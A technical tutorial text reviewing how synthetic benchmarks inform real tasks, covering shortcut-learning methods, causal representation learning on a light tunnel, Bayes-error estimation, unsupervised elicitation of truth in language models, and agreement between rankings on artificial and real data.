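Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on images that join a handwritten digit to a photograph. In the labelled set, zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks. When digits and vehicles were paired freely, DivDis classified more than 75% of images correctly, while ordinary training and two methods designed to resist shortcuts did no better than guessing. They also tested it on photographs of birds, where the background perfectly predicted the label in training. DivDis was 82.4% accurate on the worst combination of bird and background, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary pair of networks.

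#### The share of conflict images

The loss contains an assumption about the unlabelled images. Suppose there are two cues with two equally common values each, and let the *mix rate* $r$ be the share of unlabelled images that are conflict images. The mutual information between the two true rules, in bits, is then

$$1 + r\log_2 r + (1-r)\log_2(1-r).$$

This is zero only at $r = 0.5$. At $r = 0.1$ it is 0.53 bits, so the loss penalises the correct pair of classifiers. Among 1,000 unlabelled images, the two true rules would disagree on 100, while two independent heads would disagree on about 500. To become independent, the heads would also have to disagree on about 400 of the 900 matched images, and one head would give each of those 400 a label that neither cue supports. The labelled images look like the matched ones, so they discourage such errors, but the parts of the loss favour different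 solutions.

The company Aligned AI built HappyFaces, a benchmark with an adjustable mix rate. Each image shows a face with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written across it. In the labelled images, the word always matches the expression. The unlabelled images include conflict images, such as a smiling face with the word "SAD", and the mix rate sets their share. The method has to produce two classifiers, one for the expression and one for the word. All four combinations of expression and word are equally common in the test images.

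The score is the average accuracy of the two classifiers. If both classify by the word, one is right on every image and the other on half, which gives 0.75, so only scores above 0.75 are evidence that a method has separated the cues. The benchmark records the lowest mix rate at which both classifiers exceed 90% accuracy, and the average score over mix rates from 0% to 30%. That range includes 0%, where success would be luck because no unlabelled image separates the word from the expression. DivDis worked best at a mix rate of around 50%, as the formula predicts. When the benchmark appeared, the best results were a score of 0.925 at a mix rate of 10% and an average of 0.903 over the range from 0% to 30%.

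#### Methods with different assumptions

*Agree to Disagree* presents a rival method, D-BAT, which trains classifiers to agree on the labelled images and disagree on the unlabelled ones. Its loss is lowest when the classifiers disagree on every unlabelled image, but the true rules do that only if every unlabelled image is a conflict image.

In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) worked out what both methods learn on a simple task. The inputs are points in a square. The true label depends on whether a point is in the left or right half, and the shortcut on whether it is in the upper or lower half. All labelled points are in the upper left or lower right, where the two rules agree. A first classifier follows the shortcut, and each method then has to find a second classifier.

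If every unlabelled point is a conflict point, D-BAT finds the true rule, while DivDis finds a diagonal boundary halfway between the two rules. If half are conflict points, DivDis finds the true rule and D-BAT finds the exact reverse of the shortcut. That reversed rule gets every labelled point wrong, so D-BAT can learn it only if the disagreement term outweighs the term for fitting the labels. On images that join digits to photographs, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points as the mix rate moved away from each method's best value. Training more than two classifiers did not help.

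Benoit and colleagues also found that the assumptions interact. By changing the unlabelled images, they could make a fully connected network succeed while ResNet18 performed at chance, or the other way round. A designer who varied the images with only one of these networks would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other, so step 4 is worth repeating with several networks.

*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method with a weaker assumption. ACE trains its classifiers to disagree more confidently, but only on the unlabelled images where they already disagree most. The developer sets the share of images to use, and this share must not exceed the true mix rate.

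| Method | What it rewards on unlabelled images | Mix rates that suit it |
|---|---|---|
| DivDis | Independent answers | 50% |
| D-BAT | Disagreement on every image | 100% |
| ACE | Disagreement on a chosen share of images | That share or more |

Daniels and colleagues tested all three methods at mix rates of 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% on six image or text datasets. DivDis did best at 50% and D-BAT at 100%, and both did worse away from those rates. With a share of 10%, ACE beat the other methods at a mix rate of 10%. With a share of 50%, it beat them at mix rates of 50% and above but did poorly at lower rates.

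ACE with a share of 10% also became less accurate as the mix rate rose, although its assumption still held. It evidently needs a share that is below the true mix rate but fairly close to it. A developer with unlabelled data does not know the mix rate, so Daniels and colleagues suggest running ACE with several shares and choosing the highest one that does not noticeably worsen its loss on held-out images. The loss gave a very strong signal on the generated images and a weaker one on real photographs. They used the true mix rates to help choose the threshold for "noticeably", so they have not yet shown that it works on new data.

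They also broke the assumption that the cues agree on every labelled image. For this they used the original set of bird photographs, where a few training images show a bird against the wrong background. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 70.9% for ACE with a share of 50%, 67.7% for DivDis, 51.1% for ordinary training and 33.1% for D-BAT. D-BAT's accuracy varied widely between runs, but on average it was worse than ordinary training.

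### Recovering factors from images of a real apparatus

*Causal representation learning* aims to recover the factors behind a set of images, and how these factors affect one another, without access to the factors' values. Researchers usually test such methods on generated images that satisfy the methods' assumptions. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) compares a real apparatus with a simulation of it.

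The apparatus is a light tunnel, a closed chamber with a lamp at one end and a camera at the other. Between them are two polarisers, filters that each pass light vibrating in one direction. The five factors are the brightness of the lamp's red, green and blue LEDs and the angles $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ of the polarisers. The light that reaches the camera is proportional to

$$\cos^2(\theta_1 - \theta_2) + \beta_0,$$

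where $\beta_0$ is a small constant for the light that leaks through crossed polarisers. Ignoring the leak, polarisers 60° apart pass a quarter as much light as aligned ones. The brightness depends only on the difference between the angles, but reflections from the frames of the polarisers reveal each angle separately, so different settings give different images. Because a computer sets all five factors, Gamella and colleagues have a factor oracle for real photographs.

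The simulator uses a small network, trained on photographs from the tunnel, to turn the same five settings into an image without noise. It calculates the other measurements with formulas for the sensors. In the real tunnel, the lamp flickers 2,000 times per second and the camera adds noise, so the same settings do not always give the same image. Gamella and colleagues chose the settings so that each method's assumptions about the factors held. The main difference between the simulated and real data was therefore how the settings turned into images.

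They tested three methods, two of which appear in the table. Each figure is an average over five runs.

| Method | Measure | Simulated | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | Correlation with the true factors (best: 1) | 0.891 | 0.285 |
| Contrastive | Errors in the causal graph (best: 0) | 2.0 | 7.6 |
| CITRIS | Match with the right factor (best: 1) | 0.120 | 0.092 |
| CITRIS | Largest match with a wrong factor (best: 0) | 0.636 | 0.620 |

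#### The contrastive method

The contrastive method learns by comparing sets of images. One set comes from the ordinary distribution of settings, and each of five others comes from a distribution in which the average of one factor has shifted. The method returns five numbers per image. To score them, Gamella and colleagues pair each number with a factor in the way that gives the highest average correlation:

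$$\max_{\pi} \frac{1}{5} \sum_{j=1}^{5} \big|C_{j,\pi(j)}\big|,$$

where $C_{j,k}$ is the correlation between factor $j$ and learned number $k$, and $\pi$ runs over all possible pairings.

The score of 0.891 on simulated images means that the theory, the code and the settings work when the assumptions hold. On real images the score fell to 0.285, and the five runs produced very different causal graphs. Gamella and colleagues attribute the drop to a violation of the assumption that the factors fully determine the image. The method has to detect small shifts between sets of images, and they suggest that noise may hide these shifts.

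However, their test has only two levels, and a network's imitation of a photograph differs from the original in more than noise. Adding increasingly strong noise to the simulated images would show whether noise alone can cause the failure and how much noise the method can tolerate.

#### The multiview method and CITRIS

The multiview method combines different measurements of the same state, called views, to find the factors they share. It did about equally well on simulated and real data, so noise was not its main problem. It recovered the three colours from the camera and a group of light sensors, even though different colours can give similar sensor readings, which violates an assumption of the method.

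The method failed on a pair of views that should have been easier. An angle sensor measures a polariser's angle almost directly, so the camera and the sensor share only that factor and the method's assumptions hold. The part of the network that processes the sensor reading learned the angle, but the part that processes images did not. When Gamella and colleagues trained the image part with the true angles as labels, it predicted them with an $R^2$ of 0.993, where 1 is perfect. The images therefore contain the angles and the network can extract them, so the method's own training is probably the cause of the failure. They speculate that colour is easier to learn because images store red, green and blue separately.

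CITRIS learns from a sequence of images and a record of which factor someone changed at each step. It failed on both kinds of data. The numbers it assigned to one factor were often better at predicting a different one. A small network trained with labels recovered the factors from the same images with an $R^2$ of 0.914, so the images again contained the necessary information.

Gamella and colleagues could not find out why CITRIS failed. They had reproduced experiments from the original papers to rule out bugs, and tried many settings. They left out a check that the inventors of CITRIS used to choose the best version during training, because that check requires the true factors. They say a broken assumption and poor optimisation may both have contributed. Since CITRIS also failed on the simulated images, its failure on the real ones is no evidence about noise. To make progress, a researcher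 would first have to find a simpler task on which it succeeds, such as one with only the three colours.

### Estimating the Bayes error from samples

For a real task, the Bayes error (the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach) has to be estimated from labelled samples. *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* (Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi, 2025) tests several estimators on problems where the true value is known. Each problem has two equally common classes of points, drawn from known distributions. The paper varies the Bayes error between 1% and 49% by moving the classes closer together or further apart.

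Wheat and colleagues also varied the number of dimensions (how many numbers describe a point) and the shape of the classes. In the simplest shape, each class forms one cluster. In another, clusters of the two classes alternate along a line. In a third, one class forms three clusters and the other forms a sphere around the middle one. In the last, the classes form concentric spheres with a cluster in the middle. They ran more than 2,500 simulations for each setting and considered an estimator usable if the middle 95% of its errors spanned less than 5 percentage points.

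Even a perfect method would not get every estimate right, because some samples happen to be easier than others. With 1,000 points per class, the measured error rate of the Bayes-optimal classifier itself was off by between −1.7 and 1.9 percentage points in 95% of cases.

#### Nearest neighbours

The most accurate estimator overall was based on nearest neighbours. It classifies each point by a vote among the $k$ points closest to it and records the error rate. With $k = 1$ and unlimited data, this error rate $e$ puts limits on the Bayes error:

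$$\frac{1 - \sqrt{1 - 2e}}{2} \;\le\; \mathcal{E}_{\text{Bayes}} \;\le\; e.$$

An error rate of 18%, for example, means the Bayes error is between 10% and 18%. Wheat and colleagues tried many values of $k$ and used the upper limit, the lower limit or the midpoint as the estimate.

The table shows how many dimensions the best estimator could handle with 2,500 points per class, and how far its errors spread at the next number of dimensions tested. It leaves out Naive Bayes, which served only as a comparison.

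| Shape of the classes | Most dimensions within the target | Spread at the next number tested |
|---|---|---|
| One cluster each | 10 | 8.0 points (20 dimensions) |
| Alternating clusters | 8 | 5.3 points (10 dimensions) |
| Sphere around the middle cluster | 6 | 5.1 points (8 dimensions) |
| Concentric spheres | 4 | 6.9 points (6 dimensions) |

These figures are optimistic because Wheat and colleagues used the true values to pick the best estimator for each setting. The upper limit from nearest neighbours was usually best in few dimensions, and the midpoint or the lower limit was usually best in more. Someone with real data can't choose this way because they don't know the true value or the shape of the classes. To make the sample large enough for any class shape, Wheat and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 points per class in two dimensions, 2,000 in three and 2,500 in four. Each image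 in the running example contains 12,288 numbers, and so has far more dimensions than anything in these tests.

Naive Bayes assumes that the dimensions are independent within each class. This is true when each class is one round cluster. In that case, the errors of Naive Bayes in 20 dimensions spanned 3.0 points, compared with 8.0 for the best of the other estimators. When Wheat and colleagues changed the shape, breaking the assumption, Naive Bayes was never the best.

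#### Two ways to fail

Another group of estimators first estimates the density of each class by placing a small bump around every sample point and adding the bumps together. With alternating clusters and 2,500 points per class, the best of these had a mean squared error of 2.6 in two dimensions and 782.6 in ten. The true values were spread evenly between 1% and 49%, so an estimator that always returned zero would have scored about 817. The density estimates were therefore almost worthless in ten dimensions. In many dimensions the points lie far apart, so the estimated density at each point comes mostly from its own bump. Nearly every point then appears certain to belong to its own class, and the estimated error falls towards zero.

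Wheat and colleagues designed a new estimator that leaves out a point's own bump. It compares the average density of points under the other class with their average density under their own:

$$\frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{g_{AB} + g_{BA}}{g_{AA} + g_{BB}},$$

where $g_{AB}$ is the average density of class B at the points of class A, and so on. In ten dimensions this reduced the mean squared error from 782.6 to 28.6. In two dimensions, however, the new estimator's error grew from 21.5 with 500 points per class to 33.0 with 2,500.

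If more data makes an estimator worse, the formula is probably at fault. Take two bell curves whose centres are $d$ standard deviations apart. With perfect knowledge of the densities, the formula gives $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-d^2/4}$, while the true Bayes error is $1 - \Phi(d/2)$. At $d = 1$ the estimate is 38.9% and the true value is 30.9%, and at $d = 4$ they are 0.9% and 2.3%. More data would not remove these errors, because they come from the theory, at step 3. The older density estimators, in contrast, work in two dimensions but fail as the number of dimensions grows.

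### Planted features that stand out more than truth

Developers want language models to give true answers to questions that people can't check. They have no correct labels for such questions, so some researchers use *unsupervised elicitation*, which tries to find out what a model treats as true without using labels. These methods assume that truth is the property that stands out most in the model's internal activity. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built datasets that break this assumption.

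One of the methods, contrast-consistent search, turns each statement into a pair of texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". It records the model's internal activity for both and looks for a direction in that activity along which the two texts get confident and opposite scores. Truth fits this description, because if "Yes" is right then "No" is wrong. Any other property with two values also fits, such as whether a professor agrees with the statement, so the search may find whichever property is more prominent.

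Canavan and colleagues used school-level maths problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. They added an extra feature to one solution in each pair, chosen at random. In one version, the prompt mentions that a professor got the same answer. In the others, the chosen solution has extra punctuation or is in a different tense. None of these features predicts which solution is correct, so a method that always chose the professor's answer would be right half the time.

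With the professor's opinion, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. With punctuation, most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy, and with tense within 2. Canavan and colleagues conclude that the professor's opinion stands out most to the model and tense least. The pattern fits the idea of a dial, but they inferred the order of prominence from the accuracy drops themselves. An independent measure of prominence, such as how easily a small classifier can read each feature from the model's activity, would strengthen the test.

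Features that were already in the data caused similar failures. One dataset contains political statements labeled for factual correctness and political stance. Every method's answers followed stance when the prompt was about stance, but nearly every method's answers also matched stance better than correctness when the prompt was about correctness. In a dataset of online comments, most methods' answers followed toxicity at least as closely as sexual explicitness, even when the prompt was about sexual explicitness.

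A direction found without labels does not show which end means "true", so Canavan and colleagues chose the end that scored better against the correct answers. The methods would not have this help in practice, where nobody would have those answers and a method that had found the wrong property could go on failing unnoticed.

They also tried two remedies. One combines many directions, in the hope that some represent truth. The other adds training on easy statements with known labels, such as comparisons of two numbers. Both helped sometimes, but not reliably.

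#### Unbalanced data and questions without answers

Two further datasets break other assumptions. Many methods rely on having about as many true statements as false ones. To test this, Canavan and colleagues used sequences of computer commands, some of which download and run malicious software. They made 50%, 99% or 100% of the training examples safe, and measured the probability that a method ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one. At 99% and 100%, no method that learned from these examples exceeded 0.75. The imbalance can't affect a classifier trained only on easy labelled statements. That classifier reached 0.87 with a large model but only 0.67 with a smaller one.

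On the maths problems, contrast-consistent search got much worse when every training solution was correct, as expected, but when every solution was incorrect it did as well as with balanced data or better. In theory, both kinds of imbalance should remove the information about truth, because the method first subtracts the average activity of all the "Yes" texts and of all the "No" texts. Canavan and colleagues call the result surprising and do not explain it. If they had tested only one direction of imbalance, they would have reached a different conclusion about how much the method depends on balance.

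The last assumption is that every question has an answer. They mixed the maths problems with statements of political values, which are neither correct nor incorrect. A good method should give solutions very high or very low scores and political statements scores in between. To measure this, they calculated

$$\frac{\tfrac12 \operatorname{Var}(G)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)},$$

where $G$ is the set of scores for the maths solutions and $X$ an equal mixture of both kinds of scores. The result is 0.5 if the two kinds have the same distribution, and close to 1 if the political scores cluster in the middle. Every method without access to the right labels scored below 0.6, including some that ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones more than 80% of the time. The mixture is an artificial one, though, and some methods simply separated maths from politics. A set of maths problems that range from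 easy to unsolvable would remove that clue.

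## Judging what a result says about a real task

Someone who tests a classifier on coloured shapes usually wants to learn something about photographs or X-rays. *External validity* is the degree to which a finding on the generated task holds on such real tasks. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, borrow a way of judging it from psychological testing. They write an inference from test scores as

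$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I,$$

where $M(F)$ is the measured performance of a set of models $F$, $I$ is the conclusion, and $A$ stands for the assumptions that connect the two. The researcher states the conclusion, lists the assumptions it needs, looks for evidence for and against each one, and then narrows the conclusion to fit the evidence.

The narrowest conclusion a test result can support is about new images from the same source. It holds if there are enough test images, and they are independent of the model and drawn independently from one distribution. A generator can be designed to meet all three conditions. A conclusion about a different task needs further assumptions, and drawing more images from the generator does not support those assumptions.

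### Four claims and the evidence for each

| Claim about the real task | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| A certain failure can happen | One verified case |
| The failure has a certain cause | Changing only that cause changes the failure, on real data as well |
| One method is better than another | Methods rank in the same order on the generated task and on similar real ones |
| A system will reach a certain accuracy in use | A test on labelled data from that use |

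One case is enough to prove that a failure is possible. For example, the network that sorted stars and moons by location scored well on held-out images without using the outline. The designer has to rule out bugs and wrong labels, but the images don't have to look real. One such case doesn't show how often the failure happens with photographs.

Generators are good at isolating causes because the designer can change one factor and keep the rest fixed. But the same symptom may have a different cause in photographs. For example, the geometry that explains errors on high-dimensional spheres is probably not the main cause of errors on CIFAR-10. Hermann and colleagues tested for an effect of object size in photographs of birds as well as in generated shapes, and found it in both.

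### What passing or failing a simple task tells us

People often argue that only failure on a simple task is informative, because a method that can't handle coloured shapes will surely not handle photographs, but one that can might still fail on them. In this spirit, Aubin, Słowik and colleagues (2021), in *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*, offer six small problems as a first test for methods that are supposed to ignore shortcuts. None of the three methods they tried passed all six.

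We can test the argument with Bayes' rule and some invented numbers. Suppose we give a new method a 30% chance of working on the real task. Of the methods that work there, 90% pass the generated test. Of those that don't, 60% pass it anyway. Then

$$P(\text{works} \mid \text{passes}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.27}{0.69} \approx 39\%,$$

$$P(\text{works} \mid \text{fails}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.1}{0.3 \times 0.1 + 0.7 \times 0.4} = \frac{0.03}{0.31} \approx 10\%.$$

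The argument is partly right, because failing lowers our estimate by 20 percentage points and passing raises it by only 9. But passing is still evidence. The average of the two possible new estimates, weighted by the probability of each result, must equal the old estimate: $0.69 \times 39\% + 0.31 \times 10\% \approx 30\%$. So if failing lowers the estimate, passing must raise it. Failing has the larger effect here because it is the rarer result.

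With other pass rates the picture changes.

| Pass rate if the method works | Pass rate if it doesn't | Chance it works after passing | Chance it works after failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 39% | 10% |
| 99% | 60% | 41% | 1% |
| 90% | 20% | 66% | 5% |
| 60% | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| 50% | 60% | 26% | 35% |

The argument fits the second row best, where nearly every method that works also passes. In the third row, the test is hard for methods that don't work, so passing is more informative than failing. In the fourth row, peculiarities of the generated task have cut the pass rate of methods that work from 90% to 60%, and neither passing nor failing is evidence of whether a method works. If that pass rate fell further, failing would be weak evidence that a method works.

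Evidence from several tests can accumulate. With the original numbers, each pass multiplies the odds that the method works by $0.9/0.6 = 1.5$, and each failure divides them by 4. Two passes would raise the probability that it works from 30% to 49% if the tests are independent. Two tests from the same generator probably aren't independent, because they share its peculiarities.

### Why a good method may fail

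An artefact here is a property of the generated task that affects the result but has no counterpart in the real task. Several kinds of artefact can make a good method fail.

- **Unfamiliar images.** Flat shapes on a grey canvas are unlike anything a network pretrained on photographs has seen, so the features it has learned may not help.
- **Lost detail.** Shrinking the images can erase thin shapes, as it did in the maze experiments of Ramanauskas and Şimşek.
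- **Unsuitable training.** Stabinger and Rodríguez-Sánchez could not get the network GoogLeNet above chance at comparing two randomly placed chessboards when they trained it on that task directly. When they started with easier versions and carried the weights over, it reached 86%, even with only one pawn out of place.
- **An exaggerated shortcut.** In the diagonal design the shortcut is perfect, while real data often contain exceptions that a method could learn from.
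- **Too little variety in training.** In one of Aubin and colleagues' problems, five numbers carry the shortcut, and its direction differs between training sets. With only three training sets, a classifier can still find a combination of those five numbers that works in all of them. With about six it no longer can, and two of the methods that had failed came close to the best possible score.

In the last case, the failure looked like a defect of the methods. To confirm that the problem was solvable, Aubin and colleagues had trained a reference classifier on data with the shortcut shuffled. Its success shows that the intended cue can be learned, but not that the original training data favor that cue over the shortcut.

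Other artefacts help bad methods pass, which raises the 60% rather than lowering the 90%. Examples are the plain backgrounds that make integrated gradients look better than it is and the traces of drawing code that helped LeNet.

In principle, a researcher can measure the two pass rates by taking methods whose performance on real tasks is known, running them on the generated task and counting how many pass. The same data show whether the methods rank in the same order on the generated task as on the real ones.

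### Whether benchmarks agree on the best method

Researchers have published many scores for methods meant to stop networks from using shortcuts, so they can compare rankings. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) started from earlier results for 22 such methods. A benchmark here is a dataset together with a measure for ranking methods, in this case accuracy on the worst group. A group is a combination of label and shortcut, such as water birds in front of land.

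The methods' rankings often differed between benchmarks. DFR, which retrains a network's last layer on balanced data, was the best method on Waterbirds, a set of images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. It was second-worst on NICO++, a set of photographs of objects in settings such as grass or autumn. Across all the methods, scores on the two benchmarks were negatively correlated. The scores varied about as much on one benchmark as on the other, with standard deviations of 6.2 and 5.8 percentage points, so the disagreement did not arise because one benchmark was too easy to separate the methods.

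#### Three requirements

Bell and colleagues propose that a benchmark for such methods should meet three requirements.

1. *ERM failure*. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), should do much worse on some groups than on others. Otherwise there is no problem for the methods to solve. They measure this by the standard deviation of accuracy across groups.
2. *Discriminative power*. Different methods should get different scores. The measure is the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
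3. *Convergent validity*. The benchmark should agree with similar benchmarks and disagree with dissimilar ones.

Convergent validity requires a definition of "similar". Bell and colleagues use the difficulty that the shortcut adds to the task:

$$K = \log \frac{P(Y \mid X, M_{\text{RW}})}{P(Y \mid X, M_{\text{ERM}})},$$

where $X$ and $Y$ are the images and labels of the worst group in the test set. $M_{\text{ERM}}$ is a network trained in the ordinary way. $M_{\text{RW}}$ is the same network trained with more weight on images from small groups, which penalises it for using the shortcut. A high $K$ means that the penalised network predicts the worst group's labels much better, so the shortcut was a large part of the difficulty. If the published values are averages per image in natural logarithms, as their size suggests, $K = 0.80$ means that the penalised network typically gives the right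 label about 2.2 times as much probability.

A simpler alternative to $K$ is the mutual information between shortcut and label, which depends only on how often the two occur together. It would be the same even for a network that receives the images in grey and can't use colour. $K$ also reflects how easily the network learns each cue. In altered versions of Waterbirds, strengthening the correlation or adding noise to the birds raised $K$, and replacing the backgrounds with plain grey lowered it. Citybirds, a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, had the same $K$ as the original.

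To score a benchmark's convergent validity, they plot its agreement with each of the other benchmarks against the difference in $K$ and measure how steeply agreement falls. The table gives results for four of their eleven benchmarks, with the second and third columns of figures in percentage points.

| Benchmark | $K$ | ERM failure | Discriminative power | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
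| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| CelebA (faces) | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| ImageNetBG (objects and backgrounds) | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |

Colored MNIST, the closest of the eleven benchmarks to a generated task, shows the largest ERM failure and separates the methods very well. Its convergent validity is lower than that of the two photographic benchmarks above that also meet the requirements, though this comparison is rough because each slope is based on at most ten other benchmarks. Generated tasks often produce a failure very clearly, but their ranking of the remedies is not necessarily the most trustworthy.

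#### Choosing the most similar benchmark

Bell and colleagues advise developers to compute $K$ for their own data, find the valid benchmark with the closest $K$, and use the method that does best there. They tested this on eight datasets, treating each in turn as the new problem. On five of them, following the advice worked at least as well as picking the method with the best average over all benchmarks or over the valid ones. Most of the gains were small. On Dollar Street, a set of household photographs from around the world, worst-group accuracy was 59.25%, against 58.65% for the method with the best average.

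One of the failures involved Colored MNIST, the closest valid benchmark to MetaShift, a set of photographs of cats and dogs indoors and outdoors. LISA, the best method on Colored MNIST, reached 72.31% on MetaShift, while the method with the best average over valid benchmarks reached 80.00%. Colored MNIST had a $K$ of 0.80 and MetaShift had 0.18, so even the closest benchmark was fairly far away, and a developer should check the distance as well as the ranking. Computing $K$ also requires knowing the shortcut and labelling it in every image. The value depends on the network, so developers can't compare a $K$ for an image network with one for a text network.

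The best method can change between two evaluations on the same benchmark. On Waterbirds, DFR scored highest in the earlier published results, but LISA scored highest when Bell and colleagues ran the methods themselves.

### Rankings on artificial and real images

*Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026) sets a minimum requirement for artificial test images: they may change the scores, but they must keep the models in the same order. A common measure of this is Kendall's rank correlation,

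$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2},$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs of models that both tests put in the same order, $D$ the number they put in opposite orders, and $n$ the number of models. It is 1 for identical orders and averages 0 for random ones.

#### Two cases from drones

In *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (October 2026), Zhi, Du and colleagues compared how four models ranked on real and artificial drone images. They made the artificial images by using an image-generation model to add debris to real aerial views of roads, and people then outlined the debris by hand. The images are therefore more realistic than coloured shapes, but there is no oracle. The models had to find the debris in 76 real and 200 artificial images. The F1 score below combines the share of debris found with the share of detections that are correct.

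| Model | F1 on real images | F1 on artificial images |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.742 | 0.667 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.542 | 0.443 |
| LocateAnything-3B | 0.518 | 0.395 |
| Rex-Omni | 0.467 | 0.262 |

The order is the same, so $\tau = 1$. To find out how much of this could be luck, Zhi and colleagues resampled both sets of images 10,000 times. Of the six pairwise comparisons, only the three between Gemini and another model were statistically settled on both sets. The other three could have come out in either order. The study therefore establishes only that the same model ranks first on both sets, which would happen by chance one time in four.

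The mix of errors also differed between real and artificial images. Rex-Omni found about as much debris in both, but it produced 1.91 false detections per real image and 10.24 per artificial one. A developer who used the artificial images to decide which errors to fix would have wrongly focused on false detections, which were much less common in the real images.

In a second case the order changed. Four other detectors had to find pedestrians and vehicles in 1,610 real images from the public VisDrone collection and 446 artificial ones. Faster R-CNN came first on the real images and last on the artificial ones, while the other three kept their order, so three of the six pairs reversed and $\tau = 0$. Zhi and colleagues did not resample the images this time, and the real scores ranged only from 18.25 to 20.45 out of 100. RF-DETR, which came first on the artificial images, scored 1.3 points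 below Faster R-CNN on the real ones. The artificial images also showed different kinds of scenes, such as fires and illegal fishing, so the disagreement may have little to do with how they were made.

#### Other fields

Agreement also varies within one field. *SPBench* (2026) compares methods for cleaning up seismic recordings on simulated and field data. Its values of $\tau$ are 0.73 for removing random noise, 0.49 for filling in missing traces, 0.38 for suppressing surface waves and 0.24 for separating overlapping shots. Without ties, the share of pairs in the same order is $(1+\tau)/2$, or about 87%, 75%, 69% and 62%. However, $\tau$ does not determine whether the winner stays the same. The winner was the same on simulated and field data for both removing random noise and separating overlapping shots, which had the highest and lowest $\tau$, while the top three methods for filling in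 missing traces changed completely.

*Synthics* (2026) uses generated physics-like datasets to rank training settings, and reports a ranking close to the one from real data. As a control, the same procedure with pure noise gave a ranking unrelated to the real one. The control matters because some settings might be bad on any data, in which case the rankings would agree no matter how unrealistic the generator was.

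### From abstract shapes to real scenes

Stabinger and Rodríguez-Sánchez report the objection that abstract line drawings are too simple and too far from natural images to support practical conclusions. They attribute it to Dodge and Karam's *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (2017), whose wording is milder. Dodge and Karam call tests with such drawings interesting but write that they "do not represent real data that is likely to occur in most applications".

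The objection is weak against a claim that a failure is possible, but the results above support it against a claim that one method is better than another. Researchers usually respond by moving toward the real task in steps, giving up some control over the images at each step.

| Step | Example | What the designer still sets |
|---|---|---|
| Rendered scenes | Pawns on chessboards | Everything |
| Pasted objects | Waterbirds and Citybirds | Which background goes with which object |
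| Overlays on photographs | Textures over CIFAR-10 pictures | The strength of the shortcut |
| Real scenes with controlled factors | Objects on a robot arm | Every listed factor, inside a closed box |

Dodge and Karam's experiment is an intermediate step of this kind. They added a controlled amount of blur or noise to photographs of ten breeds of dog. People recognised the distorted dogs better than three networks did, even after the networks had trained on distorted images.

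With pasted objects and overlays, a person again supplies the object's label, so it may be wrong. The flows trained on animal photographs provide exact posteriors but no named factors that a designer could change.

If a finding still holds after a step, it probably doesn't depend on the property that the step added. Park and colleagues, for example, found that a more predictive texture lowered conflict accuracy for both handwritten digits and photographs. If the finding disappears, the designer can look for the reason in what the step changed, as when one method succeeded on the light tunnel's simulated photographs but not on the real ones.

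#### The same scene in three versions

*MPI3D*, the dataset presented in *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* (2019), lets researchers compare several steps directly. A robot arm holds a printed object in front of three cameras inside a closed box. The dataset contains a photograph of each of the 1,036,800 combinations of six colours, six shapes, two sizes, three camera heights, three background colours and 40 positions for each of the arm's two joints. It also contains two rendered versions of each photograph, one simple and one nearly indistinguishable from the original.

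The researchers trained 270 networks to recover the factors without labels, using six methods with five settings each. Networks trained on rendered images did poorly on the photographs, but the choice of method and settings transferred much better. A combination chosen because it did best on the realistic renderings beat a randomly chosen one on the photographs 72% of the time. With the simple renderings, the figure was 78%.

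The more realistic images were no better as a guide, and may have been worse. Effort spent on realistic lighting and surfaces may therefore not help a designer who wants to compare methods. However, the simple renderings may have been useful because all three versions share the same factors in the same proportions.

### Calibrating the generator to real data

Calibrating a generator means setting its distributions from measurements of the real task. In the running example, a designer could measure the sizes of objects in the real images, how often colour and shape go together, and how much the shades vary, then draw the settings from the measured distributions.

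Zhi and colleagues made such measurements for five kinds of scene, using the artificial drone images that had changed the order of the detectors. They found the size that a quarter of real objects fall below, then measured the share of artificial objects below it. For illegal fishing, illegal parking and water rescue, the share was about 1% or less, instead of the 25% expected if the sizes matched. Pedestrians appeared in 81% of the real parking scenes and in none of the artificial ones. Small objects are usually harder to detect, so a set with so few of them could favour different detectors. Zhi and colleagues do not claim that this caused the change in order. A designer with a generator could check by correcting only the object sizes and testing the detectors again.

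If the real factors are correlated, the generator has to match those correlations as well as each factor separately. For example, if small objects are usually dark, a generator that draws size and brightness independently will produce too many small, bright objects. The designer can measure correlations only between factors that someone has thought to record.

An August 2026 proposal applies calibration to the problem of how people can supervise AI systems whose work they can't check, for which real answers are scarce. One idea is to have the systems criticise each other's arguments and to reward them according to the outcome. To compare such reward schemes, the researchers use a program to generate networks of theorems. The program fixes in advance which theorems are true and how much each one helps to prove others. The researchers then train very small agents, with fewer than 10,000 parameters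 in total, to prove chosen theorems in these networks. The program serves as the oracle, and the networks can be much larger than any problem a person could check.

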